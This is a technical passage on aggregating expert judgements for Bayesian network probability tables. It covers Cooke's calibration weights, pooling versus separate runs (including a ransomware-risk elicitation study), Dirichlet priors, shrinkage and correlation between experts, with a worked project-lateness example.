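Roger Cooke's classical model bases the weights on a test. The experts answer the real questions and also seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. The firm could ask how many of the 80 projects it finished between 2019 and 2023 were late. For each seed question, the expert gives three values, which they judge the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across the seed questions.

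The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit that pattern. With N seed questions, and s as the share of true answers that fell into an interval with a stated probability p, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s / p)

and looks up how likely a value of T or higher would be by chance for a perfectly calibrated expert, using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score. A score near 1 means that the answers fit well, and a score near 0 means that luck could hardly explain the misfit. For ten seed questions, it works out like this:

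| True answers in the four intervals, lowest to highest | Missed by the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 1, 8, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |

The ranges given by the expert in the third line contained nine of the ten true answers, but this expert nearly always guessed too high, and the score penalises that too. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, acknowledge that the chi-square approximation is not very good for so few questions. With ten questions, the score can detect only large differences between experts, but they say the differences are usually large.

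The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. The analyst chooses an interval slightly wider than the range covering all the experts' answers and the true value, then measures how much more concentrated each expert's distribution is than a flat one over that interval. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 40 and 60 scores 0.85, and one who gives 38, 40 and 44 scores 2.27.

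An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness. If the accurate expert in the first line of the table gave the wide ranges and the overconfident one in the last line gave the narrow ranges, the accurate expert would get about 170 times the weight. Calibration dominates, and informativeness matters mostly between experts who are about equally well calibrated. In the full version, the analyst also drops everyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the pooled distribution the best score on the seed questions, scoring it as if it were another expert.

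Nane and Cooke explain why they don't simply use the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts based on squared errors. They imagine two forecasters who each give 1000 daily probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains exactly as often as the forecasts imply. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days with a forecast above 50%. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets a much better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34 (lower is better). Nane and Cooke count this against the score, though one could argue that the second forecaster is more useful, because anyone who spotted the pattern could correct the numbers. The entries in a conditional probability table go into the calculation as the experts stated them, so calibration is the safer thing to reward.

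### Performance weights against equal weights

Supporters of Cooke's model have a lot of data, because its users routinely collect seed answers. Cooke and colleagues compared ways of turning the answers of 530 experts into single forecasts. The simplest method was to average the experts' medians. Pooling their whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the pool improved on this by 46%, and using performance weights instead raised the improvement to 65%. More than two thirds of the 65% gain thus came from taking the experts' uncertainty into account, which needs no seed questions. Unlike an average of medians, the median of a pool leans towards experts who gave narrow ranges.

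Performance weights also seem to keep their advantage when accuracy is measured in other ways. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* compares five measures of accuracy, and performance weights score better than equal weights on four of them. The exception is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between an expert's whole distribution and the true value. According to the same paper, the CRPS fails to capture important biases. Nane and Cooke, however, found that weights based on a version of the CRPS are competitive with Cooke's on accuracy. The case for some kind of performance weighting is therefore stronger than the case for Cooke's particular formula.

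One objection to Cooke's model is that its weights depend on the choice of seed questions. In the motor neurone disease study, the model gave expert 1 no weight and experts 2 and 3 weights of 0.52 and 0.48. Without the four seed questions about rates per 100,000 people, expert 1 would have had the largest weight, 0.45, and experts 2 and 3 would have had 0.26 and 0.29. Many analysts use about ten seed questions. Williams and colleagues cite one estimate that a reliable test needs more than ten, and another that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1546 judgements.

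Another objection is that experts tend to go wrong on the same questions. Nane and Cooke examined where the true answers fell within the distributions that 20 experts gave for 16 seed questions in a study of ice sheets. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. On one question, the truth lay below the 90% range of 15 of the 20 experts. Averaging cannot cancel an error that most of the panel shares. Performance weights could, but only if the few experts who were right are right consistently. The 2% figure understates the differences between experts, however, because an expert who misses equally often on both sides gets the same average position as one who never misses.

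Shared surprises also distort calibration scores, because the chi-square calculation assumes that the seed questions are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examines what happens when they are not. One published panel on political violence answered 21 seed questions, eight of which each asked for the number of terrorist attacks in a different region in 2016. If 2016 was an unusual year worldwide, a good expert could miss all eight. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carried as much information as about 11 independent ones, or 8 to 15 depending on the assumptions. In simulations with strongly related questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 with the usual calculation, when only 5% should.

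Correcting for this made the scores easier to interpret but did not improve the forecasts. In the political violence panel, all 15 experts with complete answers scored below 0.001 before the correction, yet one of them received 98% of the weight. The correction raised the scores by a factor of ten to a hundred and moved 13% of the weight to two other experts, but the panel still looked poorly calibrated.

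Calleo also simulated complete panels, each with eight experts and 20 seed questions, and scored the pooled forecasts on 40 new questions. Cooke's weights without a cut-off gave errors 13% to 19% lower than equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, the results ranged from 6% better to 1% worse than equal weights. The cut-off left the pool with the equivalent of only 1.2 to 1.5 experts, so it lost what the others knew. The simulated panels included some people with inside information about the answers and others who were plainly biased. Performance weights would help less on a panel of similar people.

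For a conditional probability table, this suggests starting with equal weights, and using Cooke's weights without the cut-off if the analyst can write ten or more seed questions that don't all depend on the same events. Adding more questions of the same kind has limited value. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent ones. The evidence also applies only loosely to tables, whose rows may describe conditions that have never occurred together.

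### Running the network once per expert

Discussion and pooling both produce one table before the network runs. Running the network with each expert's own tables and averaging the results instead can give a different answer.

Suppose an event happens only if two steps in a chain both succeed. Expert A gives each step a probability of 0.2 and expert B gives each 0.8. Averaging the tables gives 0.5 for each step, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the event. Running the chain separately for each expert gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for A and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for B, which average 0.34.

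The gap arises because the expert who gives the higher probability for one step also gives the higher one for the other. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive here (0.09). If A had said 0.2 and 0.8, and B 0.8 and 0.2, each run would give 0.16, below the 0.25 from the averaged tables. Longer chains can widen the gap. With five steps, and the same two experts at 0.2 and 0.8 throughout, averaging the tables gives 0.03 and averaging the results gives 0.16.

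Which figure is right depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose one of them is right about the whole subject and the analyst can't tell which. If the first step succeeds, that favours B, who thought it four times as likely as A did. B's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability of the second step rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Multiplying by 0.5 for the first step gives 0.34. Separate runs do this updating automatically, while averaged tables leave the second step at 0.5 whatever happens in the first. So if one expert is optimistic about everything, or has a different theory of how the system works, the analyst should average the results of separate runs rather than the tables.

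Suppose instead that both experts make unrelated errors around a true value near the middle. Averaging each table cancels some of the error before it is multiplied along the chain, so 0.25 is the better estimate. Averaging is also better for a panel of specialists, because a run that uses one person's tables throughout relies on that person's weakest subjects as much as on their strongest.

When the experts disagree about only one table, averaging their tables before running the network gives the same forecast as averaging the forecasts from separate runs, because the forecast is then a weighted sum of that table's entries. In the project network, all five experts use the same probabilities for the supplier and the scope. For experts 1 and 2, both methods give a forecast of 0.279. The methods give different results when reasoning backwards from an outcome to its cause, because that involves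 a division, but the difference is very small when the experts are this close. Given a late project, the probability that the supplier failed is 0.472 from separate runs and 0.470 from the averaged table.

Separate runs also show the decision maker that the forecast depends on which expert to believe, and this is useful regardless of which average is better. They give 0.04 and 0.64, whereas the averaged table gives only 0.25. But a single set of tables is much easier to publish, inspect and update, and many users of a network want one answer.

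### How three teams combined their experts

Blomaard and colleagues describe three networks whose builders faced the same problem and solved it differently:

| | Pollinators in Britain | Food security in Victoria, Australia | Polar bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| What they filled in | 32 values | 48 values | Tables for 21 variables |
| Procedure | IDEA, two rounds | IDEA, two rounds | A spreadsheet passed round the team |
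| Test of the experts | Yes, no significant differences | Yes | None |
| Combination | Equal weights | Performance weights | Consensus |

The pollinator team tested its experts and then weighted them equally because their calibration scores did not differ significantly. That seems the right response, although a short test would detect only a large difference. The food security team used the scores to weight its five experts. Barons and colleagues, who worked with both sets of answers, had each person's best estimates and 90% ranges from a private second round, so other analysts can still combine them differently, as Blomaard and colleagues did.

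The polar bear network has 48 variables. The team gave the 27 without parents uniform distributions and filled in the tables for the other 21 by agreement. Because only the agreed figures are available, a reader can't tell which entries all eight experts found obvious and which they argued over. The procedure was also much looser than SHELF. The experts circulated a file, so each could see what earlier ones had written before forming a view, which invites anchoring. The procedure's weaknesses therefore don't count against a facilitated discussion.

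Network size probably explains much of the difference. Collecting private answers in two rounds is practical for 32 or 48 values, but far less so for 21 tables, one of which has 288 entries. None of the three teams had outcomes to compare the combined tables with, so the networks show which methods are workable, but not which is most accurate.

### Nine experts on ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), a study led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, used separate runs. The researchers built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of cyberattack to estimate how much AI would add to the damage. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one kind, a ransomware attack on small companies by a fairly capable criminal group. The researchers used language models in place of experts for the other eight.

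The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The network multiplies the number of criminal groups, the attacks that each attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The probability of success is broken into steps, each conditional on the one before. The experts estimated how ten factors in this network would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. There were five levels of difficulty, so each expert made 50 estimates per round. The IDEA protocol requires four numbers for each estimate, or 200 in total, and the experts also gave their reasons. They did this twice, on their own time, with an online workshop in between. Murray and colleagues, who describe the method, estimate that a single network takes up to a month of part-time work.

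The researchers then fitted a beta distribution to each expert's answer for every probability, and a related PERT distribution for quantities without an upper limit. They had treated each best guess as the most likely value, because that is what people tend to report, and most likely values can't simply be averaged across experts or multiplied along a chain. Each run of the simulation draws all its factors from one expert, whom the software picks at random with equal probability, so the result is an equally weighted linear pool of nine separate forecasts.

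The experts disagreed most about how many groups would attack, how often, and how much damage they would do. Their probability estimates were much closer together. As the benchmark tasks got harder, disagreement about the quantities grew, while disagreement about the probabilities stayed about the same. This may reflect real uncertainty about how such capable systems would affect crime, but the researchers point out that it could also be an artefact, since a probability can't exceed 1 and the number of attacks has no upper limit.

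They also tested whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges. The rank correlation between distance from the average and width of the range was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so only some experts seem to have taken their distance from the others into account. This correlation measures consistency, not accuracy, because the whole group may be wrong. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having ignored that baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty.

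The experts' forecasts of total damage were so skewed that the mean lay above the range containing the middle half of the simulated values. Separate runs tend to produce this skew when a model multiplies several factors. If one expert thinks that AI will double each of four factors and another expects no change, their separate runs give 16 and 1 times the baseline, which average 8.5. Averaging the factors first would give 1.5 for each, and a result of about 5 times the baseline. The most pessimistic expert has the greatest influence on the mean with either method, but more with separate runs. Readers of such a forecast need the median and the spread as well as the mean.

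Each run uses one expert's estimates throughout, but the software draws each factor independently from that person's distributions. An expert who is unsure how good small companies' defences are would be unsure about several steps at once. With independent draws, high values on some steps partly cancel out low values on others, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the simulated uncertainty. The panel was also a convenience sample of people willing to do the work, and the researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

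The researchers could run the network separately for each expert because they asked the same people every question and required a full set of estimates from each. That requirement probably helps explain why only nine of the 43 accepted. The firm with the late project would first have to find another way to fill the row that three of its experts skipped.

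## Using a prior to stabilise rows that few experts answered

Only two of the five experts have still answered for the firm's last row. The firm can use their average of 0.90 as its estimate, or combine that average with a prior that counts as a stated number of extra answers. "Prior-regularised aggregation" is a description of the second approach, not the name of an established method.

Most of the literature on priors in Bayesian networks covers a different problem, in which the experts' opinion is the prior and observed cases update it. The arithmetic is nearly identical when the firm's answers replace the cases, so it is easy to reuse a weight from one problem in the other, where it may make no sense.

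### Expert opinion as the prior

The usual prior for a row is a Dirichlet distribution, which gives the plausibility of each possible set of probabilities for that row. It has one positive number for each state of the child, and these numbers behave like counts of imagined cases. For a yes/no child, it is the beta distribution. Suppose an expert's knowledge of projects whose supplier failed is equivalent to seeing 20 such projects, 12 of them late. The Dirichlet numbers are then 12 and 8, and the expected probability of lateness is 12/20 = 0.60. Their sum, 20, is the prior's pseudo-count, or equivalent sample size. Real cases add to the counts. If two of the next five such projects are late, the numbers become 14 and 11, and the probability falls to 0.56.

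Experts rarely think in imagined cases, but analysts can work out the count from a range. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013), in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*, describe how three children's heart specialists estimated how often newborns with various heart diseases show particular signs. For one disease, hypoplastic left heart, they thought that 30% to 40% of babies would have the sign known as grunting. The researchers assumed a two-to-one chance that the true figure lay in this range, which makes half its width one standard error. The standard error of a proportion m in n cases is √(m(1 − m)/n), so

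n = m(1 − m) / (half-range)² = 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.05² = 91

The specialists' opinion therefore counts as 91 babies, 32 of them grunting. One more grunting baby with the disease would raise the probability from 32/91 = 0.352 to 33/92 = 0.359. After a year the hospital had seen 19 babies with the disease, seven of them grunting, and the probability had moved only to 0.355. *aHUGIN* (Olesen, Lauritzen and Jensen, 2013), which describes software that updates networks in this way, uses the exact variance of the distribution, m(1 − m)/(n + 1), which gives 90 instead of 91.

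That difference is trivial, but the interpretation of the range matters. Spiegelhalter and colleagues say they chose theirs "somewhat arbitrarily". If the specialists had meant a 90% range, half its width would be 1.645 standard errors and their opinion would count as much as data on 246 babies. Halving the width of a range quadruples this number. Since experts' ranges are usually too narrow, the formula probably overstates their experience, and an analyst could reasonably treat its result as an upper limit.

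If the child variable has several states, each state's range gives a different count, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues use the lowest. For the main problem in babies with another disease, aortic stenosis, a range of 90% to 95% for heart failure implies 111 cases and a range of 2% to 7% for a heart murmur implies 69, so the row's count is 69. If an expert gives a range of 0% to 0% for one answer and 100% to 100% for the other, the count is infinite, and no number of real cases could change the row. The researchers favoured reading such answers as 0% to 4%, which the formula converts to 49 cases.

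Analysts can also ask experts for the count directly. Calley and Williamson (2025) recommend two questions in *stCEG*, software for chain event graphs (tree-shaped relatives of Bayesian networks). The expert first says how many people they would be comfortable sending down a branch, giving a larger number if they are more certain, and then how those people would divide. An expert who sends 100 people down the branch for physical assaults and expects 62 female and 38 male victims has given a Dirichlet prior of 62 and 38. In one branch of their example, combining a prior of 31 and 19 with data of 98 and 147 lowered the first probability from 0.62 to 0.44.

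Researchers disagree on how the count should vary between rows. In *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013), each row gets the overall count times the probability of its combination of parent values. If the firm's experts had experience of 12 projects, the four rows would get 6.7, 1.7, 2.9 and 0.7. This makes sense if the whole table comes from one history of projects. Calley and Williamson's two questions keep the rows' counts independent, because experts who think the imagined cases must add up across the tree may overstate their knowledge of an unfamiliar branch. Independent counts suit the firm better, since a manager who specialises in rescuing projects may know the rarest row best.

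An expert prior should lose influence as cases come in, but only where there are cases to record. Olesen and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients of a chest clinic. When every variable was observed, the starting values stopped mattering after a few hundred cases. When only four of the eight were observed, the program overestimated how many smokers had bronchitis and underestimated how often bronchitis causes breathlessness. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts for the observed variables were right, but the split between the hidden ones still depended on the prior. The program can also discount old cases to keep the effective number of cases below a chosen limit. In a test where smoking became steadily rarer, a limit of 1000 cases followed the change almost correctly, while a limit of 100 made the estimate fluctuate.

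### Expert answers as the evidence

For the firm, a simple weighted average combines the answers with the prior. With n answers, a prior mean m₀ and a prior weight k, it is

estimate = (n × mean of the answers + k × m₀) / (n + k)

This is the Dirichlet update with answers in place of cases. The answers get a weight of n/(n + k) and the prior gets the rest, so a prior with k = 2 supplies half of the estimate for a row with two answers but only a sixth for a row with ten. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the estimates towards the prior mean.

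One possible prior for the last row is the noisy-OR figure. After expert 5's correction, the averages for the other three rows are 0.14, 0.58 and 0.33, from which noisy-OR gives 0.67 for a project with both problems. With k = 2 the estimate is (2 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.67) / 4 = 0.79. The table compares this with other sources:

| Source of the prior mean | Prior mean | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
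| Uniform (both states equally likely) | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Overall probability of a late project | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Average of the two neighbouring rows | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Regression without interactions | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The choice of source matters at least as much as the weight. Every prior here lowers the estimate, from barely to almost by half.

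A uniform prior does the most harm to estimates for rare events. With k = 2, it would move the first row, where all five experts put the probability of lateness between 0.10 and 0.20, from 0.14 to 0.24. Applied to all four rows, it would raise the overall probability of a late project from 0.293 to 0.347, enough to make the firm book extra staff if its threshold is 0.30. In *Hierarchical Multinomial-Dirichlet model for the estimation of conditional probability tables*, Azzimonti, Corani and Zaffalon (2017) analyse the error for observed counts. If the row's probabilities come from a distribution with a different mean, the uniform prior increases the squared error by the square of the distance it shifts the estimate. For the first row, that distance is 2/7 × (0.50 − 0.14), or 0.10.

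The overall rate of lateness is a better prior for an average row, but the row that few experts answered is not average, because it describes a project with two problems. With k = 5, the prior would move that row's estimate to 0.47, below the 0.58 for a failed supplier alone, so the project with two problems would look safer. Applying the same prior to every row would restore the order here, but only by lowering the well-answered 0.58 to 0.44.

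Borrowing from neighbouring rows has a clearer rationale. *Efficient Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Linear Smoothing* (2025) is based on the expectation that rows are more alike when they differ in the state of one parent than when they differ in the states of all parents. This works well in the middle of a large table, where a row has neighbours on both sides. The firm's row with few answers is in a corner, with only milder cases next to it, so their average is bound to be too low.

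A computed table allows for the row's position and, because it uses the other rows as inputs, changes only the row that few experts answered. The firm can also test it against experts' answers. For the two experts who filled in the last row, noisy-OR was off by 0.34 and 0.16, and the regression by 0.16 and 0.03. Two experts are a small test, but the regression is the more defensible prior here.

### How much weight the prior deserves

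The weight k is the number of answers that the prior is worth. If the errors of the answers and of the prior are all independent, the best value is

k = (typical error of one answer)² / (typical error of the prior)²

A prior as accurate as one expert gets k = 1. A prior twice as accurate gets k = 4, and a prior half as accurate gets k = 0.25. Choosing k = 2 or k = 5 for noisy-OR therefore assumes that the formula is more accurate about troubled projects than any of the firm's experts.

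The two misses give a rough idea of how much weight each of the firm's priors should get. The typical error (the square root of the average squared miss) is 0.27 for noisy-OR and 0.12 for the regression. If a single expert is typically wrong by 0.10, noisy-OR should count as about a seventh of an expert's answer and the regression as about three quarters. The estimate for the last row is then 0.89 with noisy-OR and 0.87 with the regression, so the choice of prior no longer matters much. If the experts are typically wrong by 0.20, both weights are four times as large.

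Analysts with bigger tables can estimate the prior's weight from the variation between rows. They can use a hierarchical model, which assumes that all the rows of a table come from one distribution whose mean is estimated from the data. Rows with many cases then help to estimate rows with few. Azzimonti and colleagues simulated tables with two to eight rows and 20 to 640 cases, and found that the hierarchical model improved most on a uniform prior when there were few cases and many rows. When they built the tables so that the uniform prior was exactly right, it was only slightly better than the hierarchical model.

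Azzimonti and colleagues learn the mean but fix the weight in advance. Dombowsky and Dunson (2025), in *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage*, learn both, and show how much the weight matters when data are sparse. Their example has 25 cases spread over six rows, and in one row the event happened in all three cases. A prior that adds one imagined case to each of the two states gives that row a probability of 0.80, while a prior that adds ten gives 0.57. No single weight suits the whole table, because a small weight works better for this row but worse for a row where the event happened in one case of three.

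In their simulations, with 100 cases spread over ten rows, the average error was 0.135 for the hierarchical model, 0.158 for a fixed Dirichlet prior and 0.160 for the raw frequencies. With two rows there was no difference. These gains are modest and came from observed cases, not experts' answers.

The firm's table has only four rows, with values from 0.14 to 0.90. Matching their spread to the Dirichlet variance formula gives k of about 1.3 around a common mean of 0.49. This estimate is rough, but it shows that this kind of model is weak for a table with strong, ordered effects, because the average of all the rows is a poor guide to any one of them.

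### Smoothing observed counts

Analysts who estimate tables from data often know priors as "smoothing", which keeps zeros out of rows with few cases. The most common choice is the Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform prior, or BDeu, which divides one total weight, usually 1, equally among the table's cells. With a total weight of 1, a table with q rows and r child states gets a weight of 1/q per row and 1/(qr) per cell. In the firm's table, with four rows and two states, each row would get a quarter of an imagined case.

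A prior this light does little harm, but its effect depends on the overall weight. Azzimonti and colleagues note that one widely used software package has a default weight of 10. According to *Robust learning Bayesian networks for prior belief* (2012), BDeu represents a belief that the distribution in each row is uniform, not ignorance about it. This is why results are so sensitive to the weight when the real distributions are lopsided.

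A recent industrial network shows how the same name can cover different amounts of smoothing. Kirbas, Sarro and Williams (2026), in *BayesInsights*, built two networks for the financial data company Bloomberg from a staff survey of software engineers with more than 2000 responses. Eight colleagues judged which arrows belonged in the networks, and the survey supplied the probabilities. To avoid zeros in rare combinations, the team smoothed the tables with what they call BDeu. Their formula, as printed, adds a constant α to every cell:

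(count of the state in the row + α) / (count of the row + α × number of states)

Suppose a child with five states has two parents with five states each, so its table has 25 rows. Only four people fall into one of these rows, and all four answered "agree". Standard BDeu with an overall weight of 1 adds 0.008 to each cell and gives "agree" a probability of 0.99. The printed formula with α = 1 gives 0.56. Reports of smoothed tables should therefore state the weight added to each cell.

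### Why five answers are not five cases

An expert's answer summarises what that person has seen, read and heard, whereas an observed case is a single new event. One answer may carry more information than one case if the expert has watched dozens of similar projects, but several answers may carry much the same information if the experts watched the same projects. The two answers in the last row are therefore not equivalent to two observed projects, 1.8 of them late.

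The weight of the prior against the experts' answers is a separate choice from the weight of the combined estimate against real cases, and the difference matters once the firm starts to record outcomes. Suppose the firm's estimate for the last row is 0.88, and four of the next six projects with both problems finish late. If the firm decides that its experts' knowledge is worth ten projects, the updated probability is (8.8 + 4) / 16 = 0.80. If it carelessly counts the two answers as two projects, the probability drops to 0.72. In the pneumonia network, the experts' knowledge had the weight of one case, while the heart specialists' range for grunting was equivalent to 91 cases.

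The overlap between experts also limits how much each additional answer adds. If every answer has the same error variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the variance of the average of n answers is the variance of one answer times (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. An average of independent answers with that variance would need only

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

of them. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same expression in a model that combines experts' log-odds, and points out that it never exceeds 1/r:

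| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | no limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The formula also works for sources that are not people. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies it to 21 language-model judges with an average correlation of 0.36, which are equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

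Correlations of this size occur among human experts. In *Expert aggregation with dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) recorded whether each expert's median was too high or too low on questions with known answers. In a panel of eight experts on the spread of material released in nuclear accidents, the average correlation was 0.55, making the panel equivalent to about 1.7 independent experts. Among five property investment managers it was 0.32, equivalent to about 2.2 independent experts. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of their panels, but the other panels tended to have few test questions, so the dependence may have been hard to detect.

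This weakens the case for treating the firm's thin row differently. At r = 0.5, the two answers in the last row count as 1.3 independent answers and the five in each of the other rows count as 1.7, so answers from the other three experts would add only a third of an independent answer. They would still be useful, because someone might describe a kind of project that the first two experts have never seen. But any prior with a fixed k now has a stronger effect on every row. The uniform prior with k = 2 moved the first row from 0.14 to 0.24 when the five answers counted in full, and it moves the row to 0.34 when they count as 1.7.

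### Answers that already contain the prior

Shrinkage treats the experts' answers as noisy measurements, whereas Kahn's model treats them as considered beliefs that combine background knowledge with something only that expert knows. Shrinking such answers towards the background rate would count that rate twice. Kahn subtracts the shared background from each answer, combines what remains, and adds the background back once.

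This can reverse the direction of the correction. In Kahn's example, which assumes slight overconfidence, two experts both start from 50% and put an event at 70% and 80%. The combined probability is 76% if their errors have a correlation of 0.95, but 88% if the errors are independent, because the experts then have separate reasons for thinking the event likely.

In the firm's first row, suppose that every expert knows that about 29% of projects finish late and that r = 0.5. If the experts are treated as calibrated, Kahn's formula moves their average of 0.14 further from that rate, to 0.08. Shrinking the average towards the rate with k = 2 gives 0.18. If each expert has separate evidence that trouble-free projects are usually on time, 0.08 is closer to the truth. If they were all guessing from the same few projects, or tend to give figures that are too extreme, 0.14 or even 0.18 is safer.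 Only test questions could rule out either case, so a plain average is a reasonable compromise for a well-answered row. This is consistent with Kahn's simulations. When the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.5, a simple average scored about as well as the full model, while a formula that assumed independence did much worse as the panel grew.

The base rate is therefore the least attractive prior when the experts already know it. The objection applies less to a computed table, because experts are unlikely to have worked out a noisy-OR or a regression in their heads.

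### Bayesian reconciliation

A more thorough approach is to model the dependence directly. In Bayesian reconciliation, a decision maker states a prior for the unknown quantity and treats the experts' answers as data. The decision maker also specifies how likely the experts would be to give those answers for each possible true value, and Bayes' rule then gives the updated belief. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, explain that practitioners have made little use of the method because it is sensitive to its inputs and these likelihoods are hard to specify. Many early models also treated the experts as interchangeable and ignored their biases, which often made the results far too confident.

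*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (Wilson, Farrow and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem by sorting experts into groups with similar reasoning. In its model, the groups' probabilities scatter around the true probability, and each expert's answer scatters around their group's probability. Two weights control the scatter, and the model learns them partly from the answers. Because experts within a group share an error, a large group cannot outweigh a small one just by having more members.

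One example concerns the probability that a pump fails, a table entry in a network for flooded infrastructure. The figures are synthetic but modelled on a real elicitation. Eight experts with similar reasons gave 0.33 to 0.49, and two with different reasons gave 0.09 and 0.11. The plain average is 0.35, and the model gives 0.30, part of the way towards 0.26, the midpoint of the two groups' averages. The model's estimate is sensible if the eight relied on the same evidence, but the plain average would be better if each reached a similar view through separate experience. The reasons they wrote down are the only clue to which is true.

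Wilson and colleagues varied the decision maker's prior estimate from 0.05 to 0.50. The result stayed near that estimate when the two weights were small, but the estimate made almost no difference when the weights were larger. The method therefore still requires a choice of m₀ and k, but frames it as the judgement of a person who has to defend it.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Kallen and Cooke tested an earlier Bayesian model that represented dependence between experts with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions. Its calibration score was 0.0001 on the nuclear panel, against 0.15 for equal weights, and 0.02 on the property panel, against 0.12. Its distributions were much too narrow because the formula behaves like a geometric mean and concentrates probability where all the experts' distributions overlap.

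The newer model does much better. On 11 test questions from a study of erosion in dams, its average logarithmic score was −0.68 (higher is better), against −1.70 for equal weights and −2.78 for the best single expert. Wilson and colleagues then applied it without grouping to 45 studies. They calculated a 99.9% probability that its true average score is higher than that of equal weights, but only a 66% probability that it is higher than that of Cooke's performance weights. This supports reconciliation as an alternative when the analyst has no test questions. However, the experts in those studies estimated measurable quantities, and the pump example has no true value to compare with, so there is no direct evidence that reconciliation improves the entries of a probability table.

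### Constraints instead of numbers

An expert who cannot give a number for a thin row may still be able to say that one probability is larger than another. *Bayesian network approach to multinomial parameter learning using data and expert judgments* (Zhou, Fenton and Neil, 2014) combines such statements with sparse data. The method starts with a uniform prior for each probability in a row, removes the values that break the expert's constraint, and updates the remainder with the observed cases. In an example with two states, the data contain four cases of the first and six of the second, but the expert says the first is more likely. The observed frequencies are 0.40 and 0.60, the method gives 0.55 and 0.45, and the true values are 0.58 and 0.42.

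They also tested the method on a network for predicting software defects, which has 80 independent probabilities. Experienced project staff supplied ten judgements, one of which was that a low number of defects is more than 80% likely when the design process is good and the components are simple. With these judgements and ten simulated cases, the method came as close to the network's original tables as raw frequencies did with 250 cases or a uniform prior did with 160.

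The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises estimates near zero, and they replaced zero frequencies with tiny values, so raw frequencies from ten cases were bound to score very badly. The uniform prior is a fairer baseline. The cases also came from the tables that the method was trying to recover, and several judgements had probabilities above 99%. A wrong judgement that strong would seriously distort the estimates.

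Their constraints apply only within a row, and they name constraints between rows, which would be the useful kind for the firm, as future work. Dominance alone puts the last row between 0.58, the figure for a failed supplier, and 1. Using the midpoint, 0.79, as the prior mean with k = 2 gives an estimate of 0.85, the same as the regression. This ignores the uncertainty in the 0.58, which is itself an estimate, but the experts probably share the belief behind this prior, whereas two of them reject the one behind noisy-OR.

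### When no expert holds the resulting view

Critics can fairly object that a prior attributes views to the experts that they don't hold. For the last row, noisy-OR with k = 2 produces 0.79. Nobody on the panel believes that number, and the two experts who know about such projects both gave higher ones.

The objection also applies in part to the plain average, because nobody gave 0.90 either. Leaving out a prior also assumes that the three missing experts would have agreed with the other two on average. But the average of these two was below the whole group's in the other three rows, and after expert 5's correction it is still lower by 0.015, 0.03 and 0.005. A prior can reduce noise but make a bias worse. If the two experts' tendency continued in the last row, the full group's average there would be a little above 0.90, and every prior in the table would pull the estimate the wrong way.

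The standard reply is to report the results with and without the prior, so that readers can see what it contributes:

| Result | No prior | Regression prior, last row only | Noisy-OR prior, last row only | Uniform prior, every row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of lateness | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.347 |
| Probability of lateness with both problems | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Probability that the supplier failed, given lateness | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

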